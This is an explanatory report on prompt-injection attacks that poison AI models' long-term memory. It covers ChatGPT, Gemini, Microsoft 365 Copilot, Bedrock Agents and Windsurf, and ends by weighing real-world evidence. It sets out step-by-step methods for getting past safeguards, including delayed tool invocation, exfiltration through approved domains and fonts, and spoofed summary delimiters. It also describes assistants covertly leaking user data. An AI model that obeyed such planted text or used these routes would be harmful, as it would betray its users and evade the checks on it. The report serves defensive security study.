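Criminals run botnets, or networks of infected computers, in a similar way. Each machine regularly checks a central server for commands, which is known as command and control. Rehberger said he had built the foundations of a new kind of botnet. An infected computer can act at any hour, though, while ChatGPT in his attack checked for commands only when its user started a conversation or said hello. But the attacker no longer had to decide in advance what the planted memory would make ChatGPT do. The attack also combined the two kinds of persistence, since the instruction to check for commands was stored in ChatGPT's memory but the commands themselves stayed on web pages that the attacker could add to at any time.

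The url_safe check, which the macOS and iPhone apps had by then, did not stop this. It treated GitHub as safe, so ChatGPT could open the pages containing the commands. An attacker couldn't use GitHub to steal data, however, without access to its server logs. Rehberger therefore looked for approved sites that let an attacker see the requests they received. He found several, including a Microsoft storage service where anyone can rent space. Microsoft Copilot's list of approved domains had the same weakness when Aim Labs attacked Copilot with EchoLeak a few months later.

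Web pages could also still plant memories in ChatGPT. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, describes how. When a user asks ChatGPT about a web address, ChatGPT has a second model, SearchGPT, read the page. SearchGPT has no access to the user's memories or the rest of the conversation, so, as Tenable notes, a hostile page that takes it over should in theory do little damage. But ChatGPT reads SearchGPT's output. Tenable's researchers planted text that made SearchGPT include instructions for ChatGPT in its answer, and ChatGPT followed them. This let the researchers plant memories and extract existing ones. An attacker would only need to leave a comment under a popular article and wait for someone to ask ChatGPT for a summary. Tenable first contacted OpenAI on 23 December 2024, three months after the SpAIware fix, and its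 advisory reports no solution.

### Gemini and delayed tool invocation, February 2025

Google's Gemini also had a long-term memory, called Saved Info, at first available only to paying Gemini Advanced subscribers. Rehberger subscribed for a month in autumn 2024 to test it and reported a flaw to Google that December. *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), an entry in the AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), records the case under 11 February 2025.

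Gemini was better defended than ChatGPT had been. It generally would not use certain sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while processing untrusted text. Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini’s long-term memory* gives incoming emails and shared documents as examples of such text. Simply putting an instruction to save something in a document would probably have failed.

Rehberger got around this with delayed tool invocation, a planted instruction that waits for a later message from the user. He had reported the technique to Google more than a year earlier. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows how it worked against Saved Info:

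1. The user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Rehberger used a harmless text about Albert Einstein with instructions added at the top.
2. The instructions make Gemini write a condition into its summary: if the user replies with one of a few common words, Gemini should save certain facts about the user. Gemini calls no tool at this point, so the safeguard has nothing to block.
3. The summary ends by offering more about Einstein and asking whether the user is interested.
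4. The user says yes. Gemini finds that the condition is met, treats saving the facts as the user's own request, and calls the memory tool.
5. The false facts load in later conversations. Rehberger confirmed this by asking Gemini how old he was.

The safeguard failed because the planted text arrived in one turn of the conversation and took effect in the next. Let $d_k$ be the outside text that the assistant reads in turn $k$, with $d_k = \varnothing$ when there is none. A safeguard that looks only at the current turn allows a memory to be saved whenever

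$$d_k = \varnothing.$$

In the first turn, Gemini reads the document and saves nothing. In the second, the user types one word and Gemini reads no new document, so $d_2 = \varnothing$ and the safeguard allows the save. Yet the context window still contains the document, along with a summary in which Gemini itself has written out the condition. To stop the attack, the safeguard would have to consider the whole conversation and require

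$$d_1 = d_2 = \dots = d_k = \varnothing.$$

This is inferred from Gemini's behaviour, since Google has not published the exact rule. The technology news site Fudzilla describes the safeguard as training Gemini not to change its memory without the user's explicit approval. Delayed tool invocation would defeat that version too, because Gemini treated an answer about Einstein as approval.

Rehberger recommended a softer form of the second condition, in which the assistant asks the user before any sensitive tool call once untrusted text has entered the chat. At work, the assistant could end up asking very often, because so many conversations begin with an email or a document.

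A careful reader could have spotted the planted condition in the summary, and Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved information when it stored the facts. Rehberger expected such conditions to become harder to notice as answers grew longer. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low and had not committed to a fix when he published.

### "Invitation Is All You Need", August 2025

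Delayed tool invocation was soon used for much more than planting memories. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Gemini that used instructions placed in the titles of calendar invitations, the subject lines of emails and the names of shared files. In a typical test, a researcher sent an invitation, and the user later asked Gemini about the week's events. Gemini read the title and listed the events as usual. When the user said thanks, Gemini opened the apartment's windows, switched on the boiler or started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user.

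Google had built a barrier against this. Gemini has a central model that plans each task and passes parts of it to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home appliances. The agents can't start one another, and each has a separate context. But the calendar agent passed its output, including the planted title, to the central model, which could then start the home agent when the user said thanks. Tenable had found the same gap between SearchGPT and ChatGPT.

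The paper lists permanent memory poisoning as one of five classes of attack but contains no new demonstration of it. On their website, Nassi and colleagues credit Rehberger and say they included the class for completeness. The 14 attacks described as demonstrated in the abstract include the memory scenario, in which an assistant spreads disinformation.

Nassi and colleagues rate the risk of this scenario as "low", the lowest rating among the 14 scenarios. The paper's method doesn't clearly support that rating. Its text describes the impact as "minor", which should produce a "medium" risk for an attack this likely. The low rating follows only from the summary table, which lists the impact as "negligible". The rating also covers disinformation aimed at a private individual, not a memory that leaks later conversations, as SpAIware's did, or one that affects decisions at work.

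The researchers proposed that Gemini should not update Saved Info after using a tool that brings in outside data, which is close to the whole-conversation rule. They estimated that a package of such measures would reduce the likelihood of memory poisoning from "very likely" to "unlikely", but they based this on scoring how difficult an attack would be and did not test it. They reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google responded with more requests for confirmation, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected text. In its statement, Google said the confirmations cover Workspace data, actions across applications and control of devices, but did not mention changes to memory.

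### ZombieAgent, January 2026

By autumn 2025, OpenAI had tried to keep ChatGPT's memory apart from its connectors, the links through which it reads services such as Gmail, Outlook, Slack and GitHub. Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, found that once ChatGPT had used a connector, it could not use memory in the same chat, which would have stopped a hostile email from planting a memory. ChatGPT also refused to open an attacker's web address that came from a memory, which would have blocked the simplest way for a memory to send data out.

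Neither rule stopped ChatGPT from reading its memory first and then using a connector, as Babo explains in Radware's *ZombieAgent*. The attack began with a file the user shared with ChatGPT. Files did not count as connectors, so ChatGPT could follow the file's instructions and save two standing instructions in memory. The first was that whenever the user wrote anything, ChatGPT should find an email from the attacker with a certain subject line and carry out the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared.

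From then on, ChatGPT opened the attacker's email before answering each question. The memory contained no web address for OpenAI's second rule to catch, because the addresses were in the email. As in Rehberger's remote-command attack, a lasting order in memory directed ChatGPT to text the attacker controlled. Here that text was in the victim's mailbox, and the attacker could presumably change the orders by sending another email with the same subject line.

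OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address, which blocked the usual way of attaching stolen text. Babo got around this with a set of addresses prepared in advance. ChatGPT opened them from OpenAI's servers, so the data bypassed the employee's browser, where earlier safeguards such as Microsoft's list of approved image domains applied. In another test, he changed a user's stored medical history, and ChatGPT gave harmful advice based on it.

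Radware does not explain how the two orders worked together. The first has ChatGPT open the attacker's email, which requires a connector. If using a connector shuts off memory for the rest of the chat, ChatGPT should then have been unable to carry out the second. The theft of conversations depends only on the first order.

Babo reported the attack on 26 September 2025. Bugcrowd, the company that handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced it four days later, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware doesn't say what OpenAI changed. The findings were public by 9 January 2026, when TripleHelix reposted a news report about them on a security forum (*‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*, 2026).

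### CoSnitch, August 2026

Varonis, the company behind SearchLeak, reported another set of Copilot flaws to Microsoft in December 2025 and published them on 18 August 2026, the day Microsoft released its patches. *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws. The first let a link start a prompt in Copilot as soon as the page opened. Varonis found it by repeatedly asking Copilot why this was impossible, until its explanations revealed an undocumented feature that made it possible. The second let such a prompt collect data from connected services, including Gmail and Google Drive, and send it out in a web address that Copilot fetched.

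The third was a memory flaw that didn't need the link. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions, Copilot saved the attacker's text as a memory and returned a normal-looking summary. Rehberger had struggled to make ChatGPT do essentially the same thing with web pages in May 2024. In one of Varonis's examples, the planted memory made Copilot say that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. An IT worker who relied on that answer might leave a system unpatched.

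The memory stayed until the user found it in the settings and deleted it. The usual steps after someone breaks into an account (changing the password, signing out everywhere or setting up the device again) did not remove it. Varonis adds that saving the memory left nothing in the logs that security software would normally flag.

Sources disagree about which Copilot was affected. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, an AI-generated summary, names both Copilot Personal and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that companies buy. Varonis names only Copilot Personal. Microsoft lists only "Copilot Web" in its advisory, and UNU, the United Nations University, states that the attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. The evidence therefore points to Copilot Personal alone. Varonis may have contributed to the confusion by writing that CoSnitch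 takes data "from enterprises" and by addressing much of its advice to companies. Employers were at risk from staff who used Copilot Personal for work or connected it to accounts that held work documents.

Microsoft recorded the flaws as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, and said customers had nothing to install. Neither company knew of any real attack. Microsoft's advisory describes the problem as information disclosure and doesn't mention memory, so it doesn't explain how, or how completely, the patch stops a web page from writing to the assistant's memory.

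## How did the attacks reach memory built for companies?

By 2025, vendors were building memory into workplace products as well as general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Microsoft 365 Copilot saves a memory when the model calls a tool. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building assistants, saves a summary at the end of each session. Coding assistants keep notes and also load instruction files from the programmer's project. Researchers got hostile text into each of these.

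### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft gave Copilot its memory tool in 2025 and switched it on by default for business customers. Johann Rehberger noticed it in the model's list of tools. He sent Microsoft five reports over a few weeks, starting in October 2025, and Microsoft later assigned CVE-2026-24299. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* gives his account.

In the simpler tests, a document made Copilot save false facts about the user and a preference for replies in Mandarin Chinese. From then on, Copilot answered English questions in Mandarin, though a real attacker would presumably choose a change that is harder to notice.

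A document could also make Copilot delete memories. An attacker could use this to erase an employee's real preferences, or to remove a planted memory once it was no longer needed. Investigators would have found little evidence of the deletion, because Copilot did not yet record memory changes in the company's audit logs.

To steal data, Rehberger also needed a way to send it out. Around September 2025, Copilot began to display small web pages inside the chat. Microsoft removed ordinary images from these previews, but a page could still load other outside material, including fonts. A browser requests a font much as it requests an image, so the font's address can carry stolen text. Microsoft's lists of approved domains didn't prevent this. They varied between the sites that host Copilot and were looser for fonts than for images.

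Rehberger first used the font route without memory. A user opened a shared Word document and typed "hi there", and Copilot found an email containing a code and sent its contents to his server. He then combined the font route with a saved memory, so that the theft would continue in later conversations:

1. An employee receives a document and uploads it to Copilot. It looks like a biography of Albert Einstein, but it has instructions in the middle.
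2. The employee asks for a summary. Copilot writes a normal one and ends by asking whether the information was helpful.
3. The employee answers yes or no. Either reply triggers the planted instruction, through the delayed tool invocation that Rehberger had used on Gemini, and Copilot saves a memory.
4. The memory is worded as a preference. It records that the user wants passwords and codes displayed in a web preview, with a font from Rehberger's server and the password in the font's address.
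5. In a new conversation, the employee pastes in a password. Copilot creates the preview and opens it, the browser requests the font, and the password reaches the attacker.

This memory leaked only what the employee discussed with Copilot, which is less than the mailbox search could reach, but it would have kept leaking until someone deleted it.

An employee had some chance of noticing the attack. In one of the simpler tests, the words "Memory updated" appeared in small type under the user's message. In the full attack, the preview also opened on screen each time Copilot leaked a secret, although it showed only a harmless heading.

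Microsoft reported that it had fixed the memory flaws in December 2025 and the font route on 5 March 2026. Rehberger thinks the December fix was probably further training for the model and better blocking of incoming hostile content. If so, a memory an attacker planted in November might have kept leaking passwords until March.

Rehberger also attacked the consumer version of Copilot, where an uploaded file could plant memories too. In Microsoft's Edge browser, he made Copilot collect everything it had stored about the user and open a web address containing that data. Attackers therefore have a reason to steal an assistant's memory as well as poison it, since it holds a profile of the user. Microsoft reported the memory-planting flaw fixed on 6 December 2025.

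Web pages could plant memories in the business version of Copilot, as they could in the consumer version in the CoSnitch case. In June 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy disclosed that a hostile page could do this when a user chose "Summarise with Copilot". According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, the memory persisted across the user's web and work sessions until the user deleted it. A page someone summarised out of curiosity could therefore have influenced Copilot's later answers about company business.

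iTnews dates Måløy's discovery to 2026. If that is right, Microsoft's December repair stopped Rehberger's documents but left another way in. Microsoft fixed Måløy's memory flaw for every customer, with nothing for them to install. Måløy indicates in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a post on his blog, that it no longer worked by July, unlike a flaw he had found in Copilot for Word. Microsoft (2026) credits Rehberger as the first to report this type of attack on Copilot's memory, and also thanks Måløy and a third researcher, Gal Zror.

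### Amazon Bedrock Agents

Companies use Amazon Bedrock Agents to build their own assistants for staff or customers. If a developer turns memory on, the service uses a language model to summarize each conversation when the session closes or times out. It stores the summary under an identifier that usually belongs to one user, then adds it to the agent's system prompt in that user's later sessions. Developers can keep summaries for up to 365 days.

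In October 2025, Royce Lu and Jay Chen of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a web page could get instructions into such a summary. *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes the travel assistant they built for the test, which could book trips and read websites. The attacker had no access to the assistant and only had to persuade a user to give it a link.

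The link led to a guide to five American national parks and their nearest airports, with instructions in invisible text below. The assistant answered the user's question normally, because the hidden text was aimed at the summary rather than the conversation. After the session, the summarising model listed the user's goals and the assistant's actions, as it should, but it also included the attacker's instructions under the invented heading "validation goal".

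Several days later, the user returned and asked the assistant to book a flight to Montana. The assistant did so and confirmed the booking. Without showing the user, it also put the booking details into a web address on the attacker's server and opened that address with the same tool it used to read websites.

Summarising is a way of writing memory, even though nobody asks the assistant to remember anything. In ChatGPT or Copilot, a saved memory depends on a tool call. With $M_{t-1}$ as the memory before session $t$, and $m_t$ as a note the model may choose to save, the rule is

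$$M_t = \begin{cases} M_{t-1} \cup \{m_t\} & \text{if the model calls the memory tool,} \\ M_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Bedrock's rule has no "otherwise". Leaving aside the expiry of old summaries, it is

$$s_t = L(T, M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad M_t = M_{t-1} \cup \{s_t\}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the new summary, $L$ is the summarising model, $T$ is the template containing its instructions, and $\tau_t$ is, as before, the record of the session, including web pages. The service saves the summary automatically, so the attacker only has to influence its wording. Blocking suspicious calls to a memory tool would not help, because the summary is saved without one.

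Even a faithful summary could be dangerous, because Amazon's default template included the line "NEVER forget any detail from the input conversation", and the text of the web page was part of that conversation. A model that followed the template closely might therefore record the page's instructions.

Lu and Chen's hidden text also imitated the markers that separate the conversation from the template's own instructions, so that part of the web page looked like an instruction to the summarising model. This exploited models' tendency to misjudge where a passage came from, which Ye and colleagues measured. Bedrock then placed the summary in the system prompt, so by the second session the attacker's text had the same authority as the developer's instructions.

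The template also gives the summarising model its earlier summaries, which is why $M_{t-1}$ appears in the formula for $s_t$. A poisoned summary could therefore influence the next one, and its content could perhaps remain there after the original expired. Lu and Chen don't report testing this.

The researchers tested the attack on one model, Amazon Nova Premier, with Amazon's default templates. They left off Bedrock Guardrails, an optional filter that can look for prompt injection. Amazon told them the filter would provide effective protection, and they agreed that it could stop this attack, but they reported no results with it on. They also said the attack did not reveal a vulnerability in Bedrock itself, since any agent that reads untrusted text faces the same risk. The attack has no CVE.

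### Coding assistants

Coding assistants read a great deal of text by strangers, such as open-source code, bug reports and documentation, and many can run commands on the programmer's computer. In August 2025, Rehberger published a report each day on flaws in AI tools, mostly coding assistants (Willison, *The Summer of Johann*, 2025). One report covered memory in Windsurf, a code editor based on Microsoft's VS Code.

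Windsurf's agent, Cascade, uses a tool to save memories without asking for approval. In Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*, Rehberger describes planting instructions in a comment inside a program file. Comments are notes for human readers that the computer ignores when it runs the program, but a language model reads them with the rest of the file. When a developer asked Cascade to analyse the file, it saved the instructions as a memory. Details of the conversation then reached Rehberger's server in the address of an image, which an attacker could make transparent and one pixel wide.

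In Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, Rehberger had already described ways to leak data from a developer's machine. A saved memory could repeat such a leak in every later conversation. It could also do damage without a leak, for example by making Cascade add a security hole to the code it wrote.

Windsurf's screen changed slightly in the bottom right corner when Cascade saved a memory. Reading the memory took a couple of clicks in the settings. Rehberger sometimes overlooked new memories during ordinary work, although he knew the feature well. He recommended that assistants suggest memories and let the user decide whether to save them, which the coding agents Devin and Manus already did.

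He had reported the problem on 30 May 2025. Windsurf acknowledged the report a few days later but didn't answer further questions, so after nearly three months he published the attack with some details removed. Windsurf then told him it would work on fixes but gave no date.

A coding assistant's lasting instructions can be in its rules files, which it loads at the start of every session, as well as in its saved memories. In an example from Microsoft (2026), rules files take up about 10,000 tokens of a 200,000-token context window. According to Adversa AI's *Windsurf Agent Security Risks*, Windsurf automatically loads its rules files along with other project files.

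Like a saved memory, a rules file persists across sessions and doesn't depend on retrieval, but the two differ in who can write to them. An attacker who can change the file, perhaps by getting a coworker to accept a contribution to the project, doesn't need to get the model to save anything. If the team shares the project's files, the instructions reach everyone who opens the updated copy with an assistant that reads rules files. But the file is ordinary text, so a colleague reviewing changes to the project can catch a hostile line before anyone uses it.

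Settings files can also preserve an attacker's changes, and they may be more dangerous. PolicyLayer's *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE (CVE-2026-30615)* describes a flaw that OX Security disclosed in April 2026. When Windsurf displayed hostile web content, instructions in that content added an attacker's program to a settings file. The file lists programs that give the assistant extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting assistants to other software. The connecting software then started the attacker's program without asking the user.

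A model might ignore a false memory, but ordinary software reads this settings file and starts the listed program every time. The attacker only had to get the model to change the file once, and could then run commands on the developer's computer.

Cisco found an attack on Claude Code's memory that affected every project and session and persisted after the computer restarted. The poisoned memory made the assistant give insecure advice. After working with Cisco, Anthropic removed the capability behind the attack from the system prompt in version 2.1.50.

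### Memory shared between agents

In all these cases, the poisoned assistant, or part of it, had first read the attacker's text. Unit 42 reported in April 2026 that one agent could change the memory of another agent running on Bedrock AgentCore, a different Amazon platform. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* names the researcher as Ori Hadad.

Amazon offers a starter toolkit that sets up new AgentCore agents and automatically creates their access permissions. Unit 42 found that these permissions covered the memory of every agent in the same company account, not just the new agent's own. An attacker who had taken over one agent, such as one that books meeting rooms, could read or change what an agent in the finance department had stored.

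The attacker would first need the identifier of the other agent's memory. The default permissions also exposed this identifier, because they let any agent download the other agents' software packages. Hadad downloaded one and found the identifier in a file inside it. Unit 42's account shows these steps and the permissions for changing memory, but not an altered memory or its effect on the second agent.

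Defences against prompt injection would do little to protect the second agent. Even if it rejected every hostile email and web page, it could still load a false memory that the attacker had written directly to the store. Only the first agent has to be vulnerable, and nobody may have thought it worth protecting.

Hadad's team reported the problem on 17 November 2025. Amazon answered that nobody should use the automatically created permissions in live systems, and added a warning to its documentation. It is not known how many companies had done so. In August 2026, Amazon introduced an option that limits each user to their own memories (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control*, 2026). Companies have to set it up, and it doesn't check whether a memory's contents are true.

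### Who writes, who notices and how far it spreads

The table compares the designs as researchers found them, before any repairs.

| Design | What causes a write | What the user sees | Reach of one poisoned entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The model calls its memory tool | A small "Memory updated" notice | One user's later conversations |
| Bedrock Agents | A session ends | Nothing unusual in the chat | One user's later sessions, for up to 365 days |
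| Windsurf memories | The model calls its memory tool, without approval | A small change in the corner of the screen | One developer's later conversations |
| Rules files | Anyone who can edit the file changes it | A changed text file, if someone checks | Everyone who uses the shared project with an assistant that loads the file |
| AgentCore with default permissions | Any agent in the account that knows the memory's identifier changes it | No notice that Unit 42 describes | Whoever relies on the affected agent's memory |

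The Copilot and Windsurf attacks would have been harder if the assistants had asked the user before saving a memory. Rehberger considers automatic saving acceptable when the user's own message clearly asks for it. The confirmation prompt would have to show the exact text of the memory, because the employee in the Copilot attack had already said "yes" without knowing what it would trigger.

User approval suits Bedrock less well because the service writes its summary after the user has left. It could show the summary at the start of the next session, but people who return to book a flight are unlikely to read it closely. Developers are better placed to catch the problem because Bedrock can record the prompts, the replies and the agent's use of memory. A developer who examines those records could find instructions that the user never saw.

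Separate storage for each user limited the direct reach of the Copilot and Bedrock attacks to one person. Lu and Chen deliberately set up their travel assistant that way. The consequences can still spread, however, because employees pass on what their assistants write. If a false memory changes one analyst's view of a supplier, the analyst's colleagues may read the result in a report, and they would find no poisoned memory if they checked their own assistants.

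## Has anyone been harmed, and what has been seen outside research?

No public report ties any of the attacks in the last three sections to a real loss. Researchers made them work, and in most cases the vendor confirmed the flaw. EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, GeminiJack, SpAIware, ZombieAgent and the attacks on Copilot's memory all led to repairs, so they count as acknowledged flaws. The Slack AI and Bedrock attacks count only as demonstrations, because Slack judged PromptArmor's evidence insufficient and Unit 42 said its attack revealed no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. The attack on Gemini's Saved Info is borderline, because Google assessed the report but rated the risk as low and had promised no repair when Johann Rehberger published his findings.

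There is some evidence from outside research settings, most of it published in 2026. It consists mainly of attempts whose results nobody measured. The one incident with thousands of victims did not involve stored memory or planted text.

### What "no known exploitation" can show

Vendors that commented on real-world use usually said they knew of none, as Microsoft did about EchoLeak and CoSnitch. The value of such a statement depends on whether the vendor would have noticed an attack. Let $q$ be the chance that it would have found out if someone had exploited the flaw. Assuming the vendor never raises a false alarm, its statement changes the odds of exploitation from $O_{\text{before}}$ to

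$$O_{\text{after}} = (1 - q)\,O_{\text{before}}.$$

If $q$ is 0.9, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were. If $q$ is 0.1, they barely move.

For EchoLeak, $q$ may have been fairly high. The malicious email stayed in the victim's mailbox and the stolen text left through a Microsoft Teams service, so Microsoft could look for evidence in both places, provided it kept the records.

An attack on Copilot's memory would probably have been hard to detect. When Rehberger tested it, Copilot did not record memory changes in a company's audit logs, and a hostile document could make it delete a planted memory afterwards. Any planted memories that remained would not have helped an investigator much, because a note that the user prefers a certain supplier reads the same whether it came from the user or from a stranger's document. For a flaw like this, "no known exploitation" may mean little more than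 that nobody had reported an attack.

### Companies that asked assistants to remember them

The best evidence of attempted memory poisoning outside research is Microsoft's February 2026 study, which found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies among the links in 60 days of email traffic. All 31 were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, in fields such as finance, health, legal services, software and recipes. One was a security vendor.

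A company typically put a button labelled "Summarize with AI" on its website, and some of the links also went out by email. Clicking opened the reader's own assistant with a prompt already written. Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok all accept prompts through a web address. The prompt instructed the assistant to summarize the page and then to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts included a whole sales pitch for the assistant to remember, including product features.

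The memory attacks in the previous sections worked only if the model acted on text from a web page or document. Here the text arrived as the user's own message, so a safeguard that covers only outside content would miss it. Microsoft says in one place that the prompts run automatically and in another that they appear in the assistant's input field. If the user still has to press Enter, they have a chance to read the prompt first.

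The companies didn't need any technical skill. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for such buttons. The sellers promise to help websites "build presence in AI memory", much as search engine optimization firms promised a high place in search results.

Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many people received the links, how many clicked, how many memories changed, or whether a changed memory affected anyone's decision. In a staged example with an invented website, an assistant saved the site as a trusted source, so the method worked on at least one product. In several cases, however, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. The serious consequences in its article are hypothetical. In one, a finance chief clicks a button that plants a recommendation in an assistant's memory,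 forgets about it, and weeks later commits millions to a cloud provider because of that recommendation.

Microsoft's advice to security teams has a similar limit. It includes searches that find suspicious links in a company's email and Teams messages and, for some customers, show who clicked them. None of the searches examines an assistant's memory, so a company can learn which employees may have been exposed, but each of them would have to check the assistant's settings for a false memory.

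All 50 prompts targeted stored memory. Microsoft drew partly on data from Defender, its security product, so some recipients were probably at work, but the study identifies no affected workplace. These attempts took place outside research, and the senders wanted favourable recommendations rather than passwords. Microsoft compares them to adware and the manipulation of search results.

### Hidden text on public web pages

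Researchers can study web pages more easily than mailboxes because public archives let them download billions of pages. Several groups have searched these pages for hidden instructions and found thousands, but no confirmed victims.

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They found more using two search engines for internet-connected devices, bringing the total to 15,387.

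The websites' own operators wrote roughly 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Many wanted to protect their content from AI programs or detect AI visitors. The most common template was an instruction to answer with random numbers, which would spoil an automatic summary without stealing anything.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow injected instructions, in 5,200 trials with 13 models. The attack success rate peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish a hidden comment from the article.

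In April 2026, Google published its own search for prompt injections in Common Crawl. It searched for known phrases, then used its Gemini model and finally human reviewers to check the results. Most of what it found was pranks, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and harmless guidance on how to summarise a page. A few injections tried to steal data, but they were crude. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase may be from a small base.

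Unit 42 was more alarmed in March 2026, writing that attackers were actively using these methods. It described 12 cases on live websites. One page, which it had first reported in December 2025, sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden instructions for any AI ad reviewer to approve it. Other sites contained instructions meant to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal, buy running shoes, delete a database, or rate a job candidate as extremely qualified.

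Unit 42 rated these cases by what the attackers intended, because it had little information about which attempts worked. It therefore rated the instruction to delete a database "critical" regardless of whether any agent obeyed it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed successful attack on an advertisement checker in actual use. It describes none of the 12 cases as involving stored memory and names no affected workplace, although the text about the job candidate was evidently meant for employers' hiring software.

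Attempts to make agents spend money have continued. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

The two searches of Common Crawl are good evidence that crude injections were rare on the public web and seldom worked. They are much weaker evidence about workplace assistants. Both searches started from known phrases, so they would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like ordinary office guidance. A public archive also does not contain private mail, shared files or internal chat, where the text was planted in the attacks on Slack AI, Copilot and Gemini Enterprise.

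### Criminal tools for sale

By the summer of 2026, criminals were selling tools designed for those private channels. *Notes from Underground*, by Proofpoint, which sells email security, describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that generated emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for AI assistants. Prices started at about $150 a month. Tarre (2026) reported the findings on 30 July in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, and more press coverage followed in August.

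The samples imitated office correspondence. One email hid a request for financial data in white text on a white background. A PDF that looked like a standard confidentiality agreement contained instructions for any AI agent reading it to email the user's spreadsheets to the attacker. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would process those instructions, because of where the tool had placed them in the file.

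The calendar tool seems more promising for an attacker. Its invitation appeared in the victim's calendar before the victim accepted it, and it contained instructions, disguised as a meeting agenda, for the assistant to upload data and then delete the instructions. Nassi and colleagues had shown a year earlier that attackers could use calendar invitations to take over Gemini, so the sellers may have got the idea from published research.

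Proofpoint reports no victims, and none of the tools it describes tries to plant a memory. Advertising a tool is also not the same as trying it on a real user. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have been slow to attack AI systems because deceiving people still works so well.

### The Meta support agent

Hackers caused confirmed harm through an AI assistant in spring 2026, when they used Meta's support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the method from a video the hackers released. The attacker used a connection that appeared to come from near the account owner's home town, asked for a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. The attacker then told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a code, which the attacker used to set a new password. According to the hackers, this failed on accounts that required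 a second login step.

The hijacked Instagram accounts included those of the cosmetics retailer Sephora, the Obama White House and a senior official of the US Space Force. Meta notified at least 20,225 people, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot*. The number of hijacked accounts may be smaller, because Meta's count may include people who used the tool to recover their own accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*.

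Meta said that the support tool had worked as intended and blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account holder. If so, this was a conventional access-control failure that attackers exploited through a chatbot. They typed their requests directly, so there was no indirect prompt injection, and neither Meta's notice nor the press accounts mention stored memory. Businesses, including Sephora, were among the victims, but the chatbot served Instagram's customers and was not a workplace assistant.

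*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), a paper on memory poisoning, cites the Meta incident as evidence that AI agents can easily be manipulated with false or misleading information, then discusses the damage such information can do once an agent stores it. The incident supports at most the first point, and it is not evidence that anyone has poisoned an assistant's memory outside a laboratory.

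### Who produces the record

Rehberger, working independently, wrote most of the reports on saved memories from 2023 to 2025, including those on ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Windsurf. By mid-August 2025, Willison had listed ten tools covered in Rehberger's daily reports, among them Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. Security companies such as Aim Security, Noma Security, Radware and Varonis reported most of the other cases.

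Companies that sell security products benefit when readers are worried. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, and in its article on web injections it recommends the company's products as protection. Microsoft sells an assistant that people attack, and also sells the security software used to run the searches Microsoft suggests.

Commercial interest affects which results become public, but it doesn't make a demonstration false, and vendors reproduced and fixed many of these attacks. Researchers get attention for a working attack on a famous product and rarely publish failed attempts, so the number of published attacks doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

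Access also limits what researchers test. Rehberger could examine Gemini's memory by paying for a month's subscription, but he couldn't do the same with an assistant that a bank had built for its own staff. Some products may have no published flaws because no outsider has examined them.

Some of the more reassuring findings come from people with no obvious reason to play down the danger. Proofpoint would profit from alarm, yet it states that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection is based on research and speculation rather than observed attacks. Khodayari and colleagues, academics and an independent researcher with no security product to promote, found that models seldom obeyed the injections the team had discovered.

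### Is the danger overstated or under-reported?

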